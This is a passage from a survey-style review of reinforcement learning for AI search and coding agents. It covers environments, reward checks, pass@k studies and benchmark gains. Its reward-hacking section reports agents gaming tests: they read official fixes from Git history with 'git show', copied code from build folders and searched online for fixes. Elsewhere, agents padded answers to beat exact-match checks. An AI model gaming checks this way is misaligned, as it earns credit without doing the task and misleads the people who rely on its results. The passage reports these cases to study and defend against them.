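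Impossible questions are as uninformative as very easy ones, so developers aim for the range in between. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answers about 40% of the paper's synthetic questions. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) produces several levels of difficulty from one question by extending it one document at a time and keeping the valid intermediate versions.

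### The live web, a fixed collection or a simulated search engine

WebSailor and WebExplorer train on live Google results. When the agent opens a page, a second language model reads it and returns only the parts that seem relevant, so this model's mistakes are part of the environment. Live search most closely matches how people will use the agent, but each query costs money, results change from day to day, and trainers can't control the quality of the pages.

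Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) estimated in *ZeroSearch* that 64,000 Google queries, enough for a 12-hour training run, would cost $586.70 through a commercial service, or about $9 per thousand. Their estimate assumes only one query per attempt. WebExplorer's training used about 12,000 questions with eight attempts at each, and the average number of tool calls per attempt grew from about 11 to more than 16. A single pass through the questions would therefore involve over a million calls, which would cost roughly $10,000 or more if they were all searches at the same price.

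ZeroSearch replaces the search engine with a language model that writes the results. Sun and colleagues recorded a model's queries to a real search engine and the documents it received. A language model labelled each document "useful" if it contained enough to answer the query, and "noisy" otherwise. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the search simulator on these examples. Given a query, the simulator writes five documents of about 30 words each, and one word in its instructions determines whether they are useful or noisy.

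This control lets the trainers start with helpful results and gradually make them worse. For a 7B agent, the probability of a noisy result rises from 0 to 75% during training, reaching only 25% at the halfway point. In a test with a 3B agent, the gradual schedule scored 34.5%, compared with 32.6% when half the results were noisy throughout. But the 3B schedule reached only 25% noise, so the gain could come from cleaner results rather than their order.

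Sun and colleagues tested all the agents with real Google searches, whichever search engine they had trained with. A Qwen2.5-3B agent trained on Google averaged 32.8% on seven question-answering datasets. The same model averaged 30.5%, 33.5% and 34.5% when trained with simulators of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. The largest simulator's lead is too small to show that training on invented pages works better than training on real ones, but the invented pages were clearly good enough for these questions.

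The simulator may work less well for harder questions. Its instructions include the training question and the correct answer, but the rest of a document it writes can be false. One "useful" result in the paper correctly puts Tom Dumoulin second in the 2018 Tour de France but lists Geraint Thomas, who won, as third. For a WebSailor question that depends on a dozen obscure facts, the simulator would have to make up many of them.

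Training on a fixed collection of real pages avoids both the fees and the made-up content. Search-R1 used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Coelho and colleagues trained on ClueWeb22, a snapshot of the web, and then tested on live search, where their 1.7B model averaged 66.0% on seven multi-hop datasets. Skills learned on the snapshot therefore carry over to the live web, although this score doesn't show whether live training would have worked better. The collection must contain the evidence for every question, so Coelho and colleagues built their questions from the same pages.

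| Search environment | Cost | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | about $9 per 1,000 queries in Sun and colleagues' estimate | results change over time | real and current pages of uneven quality |
| Fixed collection | hosting and computing, but no commercial search fee | the same pages remain available | real pages, but dated and incomplete |
| Simulated search engine | $0.28 to $1.11 per 1,000 queries, depending on the simulator's size | trainers control quality, but the wording can vary | invented text that may contain false details |

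### Invented tools and users

A search agent needs only a few tools, but a general assistant may have to use hundreds it has never seen. Training on real services at this scale raises problems of cost, privacy and access. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), which reports on an earlier Moonshot AI model (unrelated to the K2 Team's models), describes a way to simulate most of this setup.

The Kimi Team first collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. To widen the range, they had language models divide broad fields such as financial trading and robot control into specific applications and invent tools for each, which produced over 20,000 more. They then defined thousands of distinct agents, each with a different combination of tools and instructions.

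For each agent, the pipeline generates tasks ranging from simple to complex, each with a rubric that lists the criteria for success and the expected tool use. Language models play users with different personalities and ways of talking. Another program simulates the tools and tracks their state, so if the agent cancels an order, a later request should show it as cancelled. The simulator also introduces partial failures and unusual cases, because real tools do not always work as described. A language model then judges each attempt against the rubric, and only the successful ones become training data.

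The Kimi Team used these attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, not as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. The pipeline can produce tens of thousands of examples, but they can contain the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator accepts a call that the real tool would reject, the model learns to make invalid calls. For programming, where such details matter most, the team added real isolated computers that run the code and its tests. This system can run over 10,000 of them at once, and the team also used it for reinforcement learning.

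### Executable environments

DeepSeek's general tasks are synthetic too, but their tools are working programs. An agent first collects data on a subject, such as hotels and restaurants for a travel task, and stores it in a database. It then writes the tools, which are functions that look things up in the database. Next, it proposes a simple task and writes two more programs, one to solve the task and one to check the solution. The solving program can use only the tools and ordinary calculation, which ensures that the tools are sufficient. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises the solving program or the checking program until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process, adding tools if necessary.

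One resulting task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that doesn't repeat a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals together must cost less than 350 yuan, and both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0. Finding a combination that meets all the conditions takes many lookups, but a short program can check a finished plan.

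DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These were still difficult; on a sample of 50, the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp succeeded 12% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 62%. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone improved results on three outside tests of tool use, including τ²-bench, while training only on search and code did not.

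Programming environments are built from real changes to public projects. DeepSeek searched GitHub for descriptions of problems paired with the code changes that fixed them. An agent installs each project and runs its tests, first without the fix and then with it. The environment is valid only if the fix makes at least one failing test pass and breaks no passing tests. This confirms that the tests detect the problem and that a solution exists. The GLM-5 Team used a similar process to build over 10,000 environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages.

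The same team generated thousands of command-line tasks. For some, one agent builds the task and another looks for unclear tests and possible shortcuts. For others, an agent turns a technical web page into a task, runs a validation script on it and revises the task until it passes. Such a script can catch a task that doesn't run, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding that affects both the task and its tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a more independent review. Several agents attempt each new programming task, and a separate agent checks the environment and their attempts for factual errors, tests that don't match the instructions, and ways to cheat.

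Sometimes an environment crashes through no fault of the model. Scoring the crash as a failure would penalise actions that may have been sensible, so the GLM-5 Team removes these attempts. If more than half of the attempts in a group remain, the team repeats some of them to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it discards the whole group.

### Four ways to check an attempt

An exact-match check is fast and cheap, but a strict version rejects correct answers in other wordings, while a looser one is open to abuse. Sun and colleagues found that their agents learned to write very long answers, which were more likely to contain the right words somewhere. They switched to the F1 score:

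F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the agent's answer + words in the stored answer)

If the stored answer is "seventeen arches", a 20-word answer that includes both words gets an F1 score of only 4/22, or 0.18. The change to F1 removed the benefit of padding, but the wrong answer "sixteen arches" still scores 0.5.

WebSailor and WebExplorer use a language model to judge answers. In WebSailor, the judge's verdict makes up 90% of the reward, and following the required format makes up the other 10%. WebExplorer gives 1 point for a correct answer and up to 0.2 for format. The GLM-5 Team found that BrowseComp scores depended on which model judged the answers and on the instructions given to it.

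Program tests suit code because they check what it does, so two different fixes can both pass. But they cover only the behaviour someone thought to test, so an incomplete fix can also pass. They also don't distinguish a good solution from a clumsy one. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026) describes an additional grader that compares solutions within a group, even when they all pass the tests, and favours the better and more efficient ones. Grading accounted for about $330,000, or 12.7%, of the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model.

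Rubrics extend automatic grading to work with no single right answer, such as a research report. During DeepSeek-V3.2's training, a language model grades answers to each general request against a rubric specific to that request. *QUEST* (2026) builds its synthetic research tasks from trees of rubric criteria. Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers using several rubrics. The Kimi Team keeps updating the model's judging on tasks whose answers a program can check, so that its standards stay tied to confirmed results.

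The GLM-5 Team combines fixed rules with two kinds of judge: models trained to output a score directly and models that write an evaluation. In their experience, the first kind gives steadier scores but is easier to exploit than the second.

A reward that accurately measures only part of a task can encourage the wrong behaviour. In *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent that selects documents for another model to use. They warn that an agent rewarded only for finding relevant documents can search repeatedly and neglect to select or verify anything. Their reward therefore also depends on the quality of the final selection and includes a bonus for using a variety of tools. It subtracts points for long attempts and for finding the answer but leaving it out of the selection.

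### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. The padded answers from open-weight Qwen and Llama models in Sun and colleagues' study are a mild case. Coding agents can cheat more seriously because the solution is often on the computer where they work. Developers usually create a task by restoring a project to its state before a fix, but Git, the standard system for recording changes to software, may still hold the later versions, which include the fix.

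*Maco-RL* (2026) documents agents that found and used such leftovers, both in training and in testing. On one Django task, an agent ran `git show` to display the official fix and then changed the function accordingly. In the CodeWorld training environment, another agent copied the missing code from a folder of previously built files. Both could pass the tests without working out a solution.

Copying the fix is especially harmful on hard tasks, where few attempts succeed legitimately, because GRPO gives a success a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group succeed. In the earlier worked example, two successes in a group of eight each had an advantage of +1.73. If seven legitimate attempts fail and the eighth copies the fix, the eighth has an advantage of +2.65, and the update makes every command it used more likely.

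In response, Maco-RL removed each project's built files, its installed and duplicate copies, and the history that contained fixes. It also isolated and restored the test files so that an agent could not improve its score by editing them.

*One to More, More to One* (2026) reports similar behaviour from a trial without restrictions. Agents listed the project's full history, opened future versions, connected their copy to the original project online and searched public websites for the fix. The researchers removed the future history but kept older version labels, because some projects need them to build correctly. They also now apply the agent's code changes to a clean copy and run their own tests there, instead of scoring the computer the agent used. Altered tests, installed packages and programs left running therefore have no effect on the reward.

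Recognising a hack from an agent's commands alone is difficult. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an automated review of training attempts by Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo. About 21% of attempts searched the project's history, and 7% looked for the fix elsewhere. The test pass rate was 56.6% for attempts that searched the history, 61.7% for those that looked elsewhere, and 60.0% overall. Programmers also read a project's history for legitimate reasons, such as finding out why a function exists. Penalising every such command would discourage some honest work, whereas removing the future versions leaves the older history available to read.

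## What reinforcement learning has added to web-search agents

In June 2025, Moonshot AI presented *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a search agent whose score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from 8.6% to 26.9%. The company credited the gain "almost entirely" to reinforcement learning. The agent answered 40.17% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. It could search, read web pages in a text browser and run code. On average, it took 23 reasoning steps and explored more than 200 URLs per task.

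Moonshot AI used a fairly simple training method, mainly REINFORCE with a reward based on the final result. In a correct attempt of T steps, step *i* received that reward multiplied by γ^(T − i), with γ between 0 and 1, so early steps received more reward in short successful searches than in long ones.

The 18-point gain is hard to interpret from outside Moonshot AI. The company built the agent on an internal version of one of its models, so other researchers could not test the starting point or repeat the training. The harness also mattered, because without some way of managing its history, such an agent could fill its context window within 10 steps. Moonshot AI's harness kept important information and dropped unneeded documents, which allowed more than 50 steps. In an early comparison, a model trained with this system took 30% more steps and performed better. The harness made those extra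 steps possible, though reinforcement learning may have taught the model to use them well.

### Before and after on the same model

Some developers of downloadable agents have removed most of these doubts by testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues did this with WebExplorer-8B, which started from Qwen3-8B, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSailor-V2*, with an agent that started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. Both teams first fine-tuned the model on example attempts and then trained it with a form of GRPO. The table gives their own results from September 2025, as percentages of correct answers ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning and "RL" reinforcement learning).

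| Test | WebExplorer-8B, after SFT | WebExplorer-8B, after RL | WebSailor-V2, after SFT | WebSailor-V2, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 7.9 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 35.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 21.3 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 44.1 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 47.5 | 53.7 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| GAIA (text only) | 43.7 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 16.0 | 17.3 | 23.9 | 30.6 |

Reinforcement learning added 7.8 points to the smaller model's BrowseComp score and 10.9 to the larger one's. *OpenSeeker-v2* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar pair of scores for WebLeaper, another 30B agent, which rose from 27.7 to 38.8. The best available estimate of the gain from reinforcement learning in small agents of that period is therefore 8 to 11 points.

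The gains on Humanity's Last Exam differ much more, probably because the training questions were different. WebExplorer's questions were about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, while the WebSailor-V2 team added a set of questions for mathematical and academic reasoning.

WebExplorer's reinforcement learning also trained the model on progressively longer attempts. Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 64,000 tokens and 50 turns to 96,000 and 75, then to 128,000 and 100. The BrowseComp score rose along with the number of tool calls. Training produced this gain, but the gain might have been smaller if the limit had not been raised.

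Live search results change from day to day, so all these comparisons are somewhat noisy. *CAFE* (2026) avoids this by testing on BrowseComp-Plus, where every model searches the same fixed collection of documents. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, answered 4.4% of the questions with an exact match. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 5.3%, and GRPO then raised it to 6.8%. A version with additional feedback on whole attempts reached 7.7%. The stages rank in the same order as on the live web, but the gains are small.

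### What the earlier stages contribute

The original WebSailor, from July 2025, came in four sizes built on Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues measured BrowseComp scores of 3.3 for the 3B version, 6.7 for 7B, 10.5 for 32B and 12.0 for 72B. Qwen2.5-32B without this training scored 0.1 when a harness prompted it to search during its reasoning. Nearly all of the 32B agent's score therefore came from training, but that training combined supervised fine-tuning on just over 2,000 examples with 50 steps of reinforcement learning.

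Li and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to the 32B model without first training it on examples. Its first-attempt accuracy started lower and rose by more during training, but finished well below that of the version trained on examples first. It also made fewer tool calls, and it trailed by the most on BrowseComp, where an untrained agent almost never earns a reward. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on search tasks without supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of correctly formatted output and caused more attempts to reach the length limit.

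This makes it difficult to divide the credit between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. WebSailor-V2 gained 10.9 points from reinforcement learning only because fine-tuning had already produced a model that sometimes succeeded. The fine-tuning examples also pass on some benefits of earlier reinforcement learning. The first WebSailor learned from attempts by open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, whose developers had used reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues kept the tool calls and had another model rewrite the long-winded reasoning between them.

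Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, also from September 2025, adds a training stage before supervised fine-tuning. According to *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025), the developers first continued pre-training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on large amounts of synthetic agent data, including plans, reasoning about tool results and choices between possible actions. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and finally averaged the parameters of several versions of the model that had different strengths. The finished agent scored an average of 43.4 on BrowseComp over three runs on 16 September 2025.

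In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for the extra pre-training stage. They hold that an ordinary language model has to learn many kinds of agent behaviour during fine-tuning while also learning to match expert examples, and that these two aims conflict. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 8.1 points more than WebSailor-V2, an agent of the same size from the same laboratory. The extra pre-training may explain much of that lead, but the two agents also differ in their training data, their exact starting models and the final averaging.

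### An agent trained only on examples

OpenSeeker-v2 is the clearest evidence that a strong search agent may not need reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues started from the same Qwen3 model as WebSailor-V2 and used only supervised fine-tuning, on 10,600 examples. In May 2026 they reported a BrowseComp score of 46.0, higher than those of WebSailor-V2 and Tongyi DeepResearch.

Their previous version had scored 29.5 with slightly more examples. For the new version, they built questions from larger graphs of linked facts, gave the agent more tools and discarded examples that took too few steps. The average example grew from about 47 steps to 65. These changes added 16.5 points, more than reinforcement learning added on BrowseComp in any of the comparisons above.

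OpenSeeker-v2 could use 256,000 tokens and 200 tool calls per question, compared with 128,000 tokens and 128 calls for Tongyi DeepResearch. That difference could easily explain OpenSeeker-v2's 2.6-point lead. The result still shows that training on good examples can make a 30B model perform about as well as the longer training processes of 2025 did. Du and colleagues did not try adding reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't rule out that it would have helped.

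Such limits can greatly affect scores. WebSailor-V2 scored 35.3 with a context limit of 128,000 tokens but only about 16 with a limit of 32,000. The original 72B WebSailor, which was restricted to 32,000 tokens, scored 12.0. At equal limits, the new agent was only about 4 points better, although it was also much smaller. The other 19 points of its lead appeared only when it could search for longer. This split is approximate because a 32,000-token limit is somewhat unfair to a model trained to make longer attempts.

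WebSailor-V2 and Tongyi DeepResearch both conclude that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. Li and colleagues trained a model on BrowseComp's test questions. Despite this unfair advantage, it did substantially worse than a model trained on their synthetic questions. They suspect that the 1,266 human-written questions are too few and too varied for the model to learn a consistent pattern.

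### Stronger agents in 2026

SearchArt-27B, from July 2026, provides the best recent before-and-after comparison on one model. *SearchArt* (2026) reports that the BrowseComp score rose from 61.00 for the starting model, Qwen3.5-27B, to 70.06 for the finished agent. Scores also rose from 62.10 to 74.39 on BrowseComp-ZH and from 58.43 to 63.49 on BrowseComp-Plus. These gains reflect all of SearchArt's additional training, so reinforcement learning accounts for at most part of the 9-point gain on BrowseComp.

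The starting score is as informative as the gain. Before any of this specialised training, Qwen3.5-27B already scored 17.6 points higher than the fully trained Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent of similar total size from ten months earlier.

*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) reports the highest scores among the small downloadable agents discussed here. Its 9B model, built on Qwen3.5-9B, scored 66.51 on BrowseComp, and its 27B model, built on Qwen3.6-27B, scored 80.49. Between supervised fine-tuning and a final stage of reinforcement learning on new attempts, the models learned from a fixed set of attempts labelled desirable or undesirable. An attempt could be labelled undesirable for giving a wrong answer, settling too early on a candidate that fitted only some of the clues, or continuing to search after it had enough evidence.

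Bathys checked its own answers during the test and tried again under certain conditions, so its score of 80.49 is not directly comparable with SearchArt's 70.06. The difference is little evidence of which training method is better.

### The rise from 14 to 91 on BrowseComp

The scores of the largest open-weight models rose even faster. The table gives some of the leading results on the original English BrowseComp between July 2025 and July 2026, dated by model release.

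| Date | Model | Total parameters | BrowseComp | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 14.1 | Liu and colleagues |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 26.4 | Z.ai |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 30.0 | DeepSeek |
| September 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch | 30 billion | 43.4 | Tongyi DeepResearch Team |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 51.4 | DeepSeek |
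| December 2025 | GLM-4.7 | 357 billion | 52.0 | Z.ai |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 91.2 | Moonshot AI |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 91.2 with context compaction and 90.4 without it. Most of the older agents in the table also kept their full history, so 90.4 is the fairer comparison. By that measure, Moonshot AI's models improved by 76 points in a year.

Moonshot AI's summary of the Kimi K3 technical report highlights reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, with attempts up to a million tokens long. But the published scores are for finished models, so they don't separate the effect of this training from other changes since Kimi K2. Kimi K3 has almost three times as many parameters, and Moonshot AI estimates that changes to its architecture, data and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient at turning computing power into capability. A model with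 better general knowledge and reasoning can guess promising candidates sooner and interpret vague clues more accurately, even if its search training stays the same.

Results from smaller agents suggest how much such changes can matter. Replacing the starting model raised the score from below 45 to 61 before any specialised training. Better examples and more tools added 16.5 points to OpenSeeker, and a longer context added about 19 to WebSailor-V2. Reinforcement learning by itself added 8 to 11. These gains come from different models and overlap, so they can't be added up to explain Kimi K3's 76 points. But they make it unlikely that reinforcement learning directly produced most of those points, unless it is far more effective in large models than in the small ones where researchers have measured its effect separately.

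The test conditions changed too, because developers use different harnesses, search engines and page readers. BrowseComp has been public since 2025, so an agent with live search may find its questions and answers online. Du and colleagues blocked links related to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many datasets, and Chen and colleagues added a guard against cheating. Without such measures, a leak could raise a score by an unknown amount.

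### New ability or greater reliability

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it couldn't solve before, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning mostly does the second. If they are right, the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and developers who want to raise that limit should spend more on pre-training and on examples from stronger models.

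Their test compares one attempt with many. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. In the earlier example of the viaduct question, the model was right in two of eight attempts. Its pass@1 is therefore 2/8, or 25%, while its pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

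Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each of 80 questions correctly on any attempt, and no chance of answering another 20. Its average score on a single attempt is 8%. Training then makes it answer 50 of the 80 correctly every time but lose the ability to answer the other 30. Its average score rises to 50%, but it can now solve fewer questions. With 64 attempts per question, the untrained model solves almost 80 questions, while the trained one solves 50.

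Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. With 128 attempts on one mathematics test, a 32B starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

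Lucky guesses could produce this result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The trained model also answered 25 correctly, with sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 23. Guessing therefore explains little of the starting model's success. They also found that distillation from a stronger model, unlike reinforcement learning, could extend the range of problems a model solved.

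None of these tasks involved searching over many steps, and Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that interaction with an environment might overcome the limit. A search agent that learns to write a better second query may find evidence that the starting model never retrieved.

### What studies of search agents have found

The first results on search agents used only three attempts per task. For the original WebSailor, Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved pass@1 proportionally much more than pass@3, which suggests greater reliability. For WebSailor-V2, both measures rose clearly on BrowseComp, while on the easier GAIA and Xbench tests mainly pass@1 improved. Li and colleagues concluded that training had expanded what the model could do on hard tasks.

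Three attempts are too few to support that conclusion. If training doubles a model's chance of answering a question from 10% to 20%, its pass@3 rises from 27% to 49%. Both measures go up, even though the model could already answer the question some of the time. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to sample the starting model enough times to find nearly every question it can answer.

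Zhai, Shao and colleagues came closer to this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026). They ran 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two versions of it trained on the same 200 questions. One learned from example searches built from the known supporting facts, and the other through GRPO with a reward for the correct answer.

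The test had three groups of 100 questions each. Mathematics problems, attempted without tools, served as a control. Comparison questions needed two searches that could be made in either order. Bridge questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding who designed a lighthouse and then where she was born. The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once.

| Questions | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
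|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the bridge questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored slightly lower than the starting model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), matched it at about four attempts, and was 4 points ahead at 64. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse in mathematics, where the trained model was ahead with few attempts and behind with many. Zhai and colleagues therefore conclude that reinforcement learning can give agents new abilities when a task requires one search to build on another.

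This conclusion rests on only a few questions. The trained model solved five bridge questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, which neither kind of training covered, each model solved three that the other missed, so some differences of this kind are normal.

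The drop in first-attempt accuracy is also unusual, since the training is mainly meant to raise it. The drop may have occurred because the trained model varied its searches more. Over 64 attempts at a bridge question, it produced an average of 45.5 different sequences of queries, compared with 40.1 for the starting model. More variety could help a model find a rare solution over many attempts while making any single attempt less reliable.

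The comparison with supervised fine-tuning provides stronger evidence. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned model missed, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the other missed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Fine-tuning had reduced the variety of searches to 14.7 sequences per question. But the fine-tuned model learned from only 200 constructed examples, so the result is better evidence about narrow examples than about imitation in general. Training on OpenSeeker-v2's 10,600 long and difficult attempts evidently did not have the same effect.

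Zhai and colleagues also found that the starting model assigned lower probability to the reasoning in the trained model's successful attempts than to the search queries. Neither model benefited from searching more than twice. They argue that reinforcement learning mainly made the model favour strategies it already had, especially ones that led to good use of the retrieved text. This resembles Yue and colleagues' account of what happens inside the model, though the two studies disagree about the result. Zhai and colleagues used one 7B model and gave it only ten paragraphs to search for each question, so the finding may not apply to agents that make dozens of calls on the open web.

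On such long tasks, the distinction between new ability and reliability becomes less sharp. Suppose a question takes 30 steps and the model must get every one right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time answers the question about once in 800 attempts, and would probably fail all 64 attempts in a test like Zhai and colleagues'. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model answers it about once in five attempts. The model can then answer a question that it almost never could before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

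Even after reinforcement learning, agents miss many questions that they can sometimes answer. Tongyi DeepResearch answered 43.4% of BrowseComp questions on an average attempt and 59.64% in at least one of three attempts. Its developers raised the score to 58.3% without further training by running several agents on each question and having a model combine their reports into one answer. This gain of about 15 points is larger than the 8 to 11 that reinforcement learning alone added to the small agents on the same test, but it requires running the additional agents for every question.

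## What reinforcement learning has added to coding and general tool use

The rise from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 on BrowseComp combined the effects of a larger model, a new architecture and more reinforcement learning. Two later releases, from Z.ai and Moonshot AI, allow a narrower comparison for coding and general tool use because each company did more post-training on a base model it already had. These comparisons still don't isolate reinforcement learning, since post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning. A much smaller model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou comes closer to isolating it.

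### GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The table gives some of the card's scores, which are percentages except for the Elo ratings in the last row.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Who ran the test of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | Z.ai |
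| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | Z.ai |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 46.2 | 66.9 | Z.ai |
| Toolathlon Verified | 59.9 | 73.0 | the benchmark's official service |
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | 26.2 | 48.2 | Z.ai |
| Agents' Last Exam (command line) | 23.8 | 28.5 | Z.ai |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | Z.ai |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1508 | 1769 | Artificial Analysis |

The largest gains are too big to be chance. The 20.7-point rise on DeepSWE means about 23 more of the 113 tasks were solved, but the gain on Agents' Last Exam is only about five tasks out of 105 and could be luck. The size of a gain also depends heavily on the test. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5.2 already passed most tasks in version 2.1, which left little room to improve, but failed nearly all of those in version 3.0.

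Artificial Analysis, which has no stake in the result, also measured a clear improvement, with GLM-5.3 leading GLM-5.2 by 261 Elo points. By the standard Elo formula, GLM-5.3's work should win about 82% of blind comparisons between the two. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, 7 points more than GLM-5.2.

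According to the same article, Z.ai kept the GLM-5.2 training recipe but applied it to a larger and more varied set of environments. In one task, the model was placed in a machine-learning engineer's working environment and had to find out why a training pipeline had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output was no worse. Z.ai's developers could not build enough environments themselves, so they had agents build them and, for some tasks, the reward signals.

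A separate agent graded each task. Z.ai built the grader without showing it the reference solution, and used its verdicts only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. The reinforcement learning method runs asynchronously, trains on single attempts, and splits the records of long attempts into compacted segments.

Based on this description, reinforcement learning probably produced much of the gain, but Z.ai gives no breakdown. The comparison also measures only the effect of additional training. GLM-5.2 had already been post-trained, so post-training contributed more to GLM-5.3 in total than the table shows.

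### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, 99 days after Kimi K3. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". Most of the description concerns joint reinforcement learning, which trains one model on hundreds of kinds of task together. Moonshot AI says it improved its training software, its isolated computers and its checks on environments so that each increase in computing power would bring a predictable gain.

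The company's internal long-horizon coding test, Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, measures work that takes many steps and tools in different branches of engineering. K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro 61.2%. A Korean summary of the announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), collects other internal results for the two models:

| Moonshot AI's internal test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon coding | 55.95 | 61.2 |
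| Financial modelling | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| Financial research | 58.8 | 70.4 |
| Business operation | 8.9 | 37.0 |
| False claims on deliberately difficult prompts (lower is better) | 23.4 | 8.3 |

The coding gain is modest, and the largest gain is in business operation, where K3 had been weakest. Moonshot AI's post gives the business operation score as 37.0 in one place and 37.8 in another. Outsiders cannot repeat these tests. Moonshot AI chose both the tests and the training tasks, so the two may be more like each other than like a customer's work.

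Public tests also show gains, but their scores are harder to compare. K3 scored 67.3% on the official DeepSWE v1.1 leaderboard, and Moonshot AI reports 75.5% for K3.1 Pro. The harnesses may have differed, since the company ran most of its new tests in Claude Code. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) gives Artificial Analysis index scores of about 44 for K3 and 55 for K3.1 Pro. K3 had scored 60 on that index in August. Its weights had not changed, so the index must have, and the 11-point rise can't be compared with GLM-5.3's 7-point rise.

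K3.1 Pro also isolates the effect of reinforcement learning less cleanly than GLM-5.3. Moonshot AI did not repeat the pre-training, but it removed cybersecurity material from the mid-training data. Mid-training comes between pre-training and post-training and uses more carefully selected text. The new model is therefore probably not just K3 with more reinforcement learning. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement gives no information about training data or computing power, which rules out a more exact explanation. Researchers can at least test the model now, because Moonshot AI has released the weights, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November.

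### A small model measured at each stage

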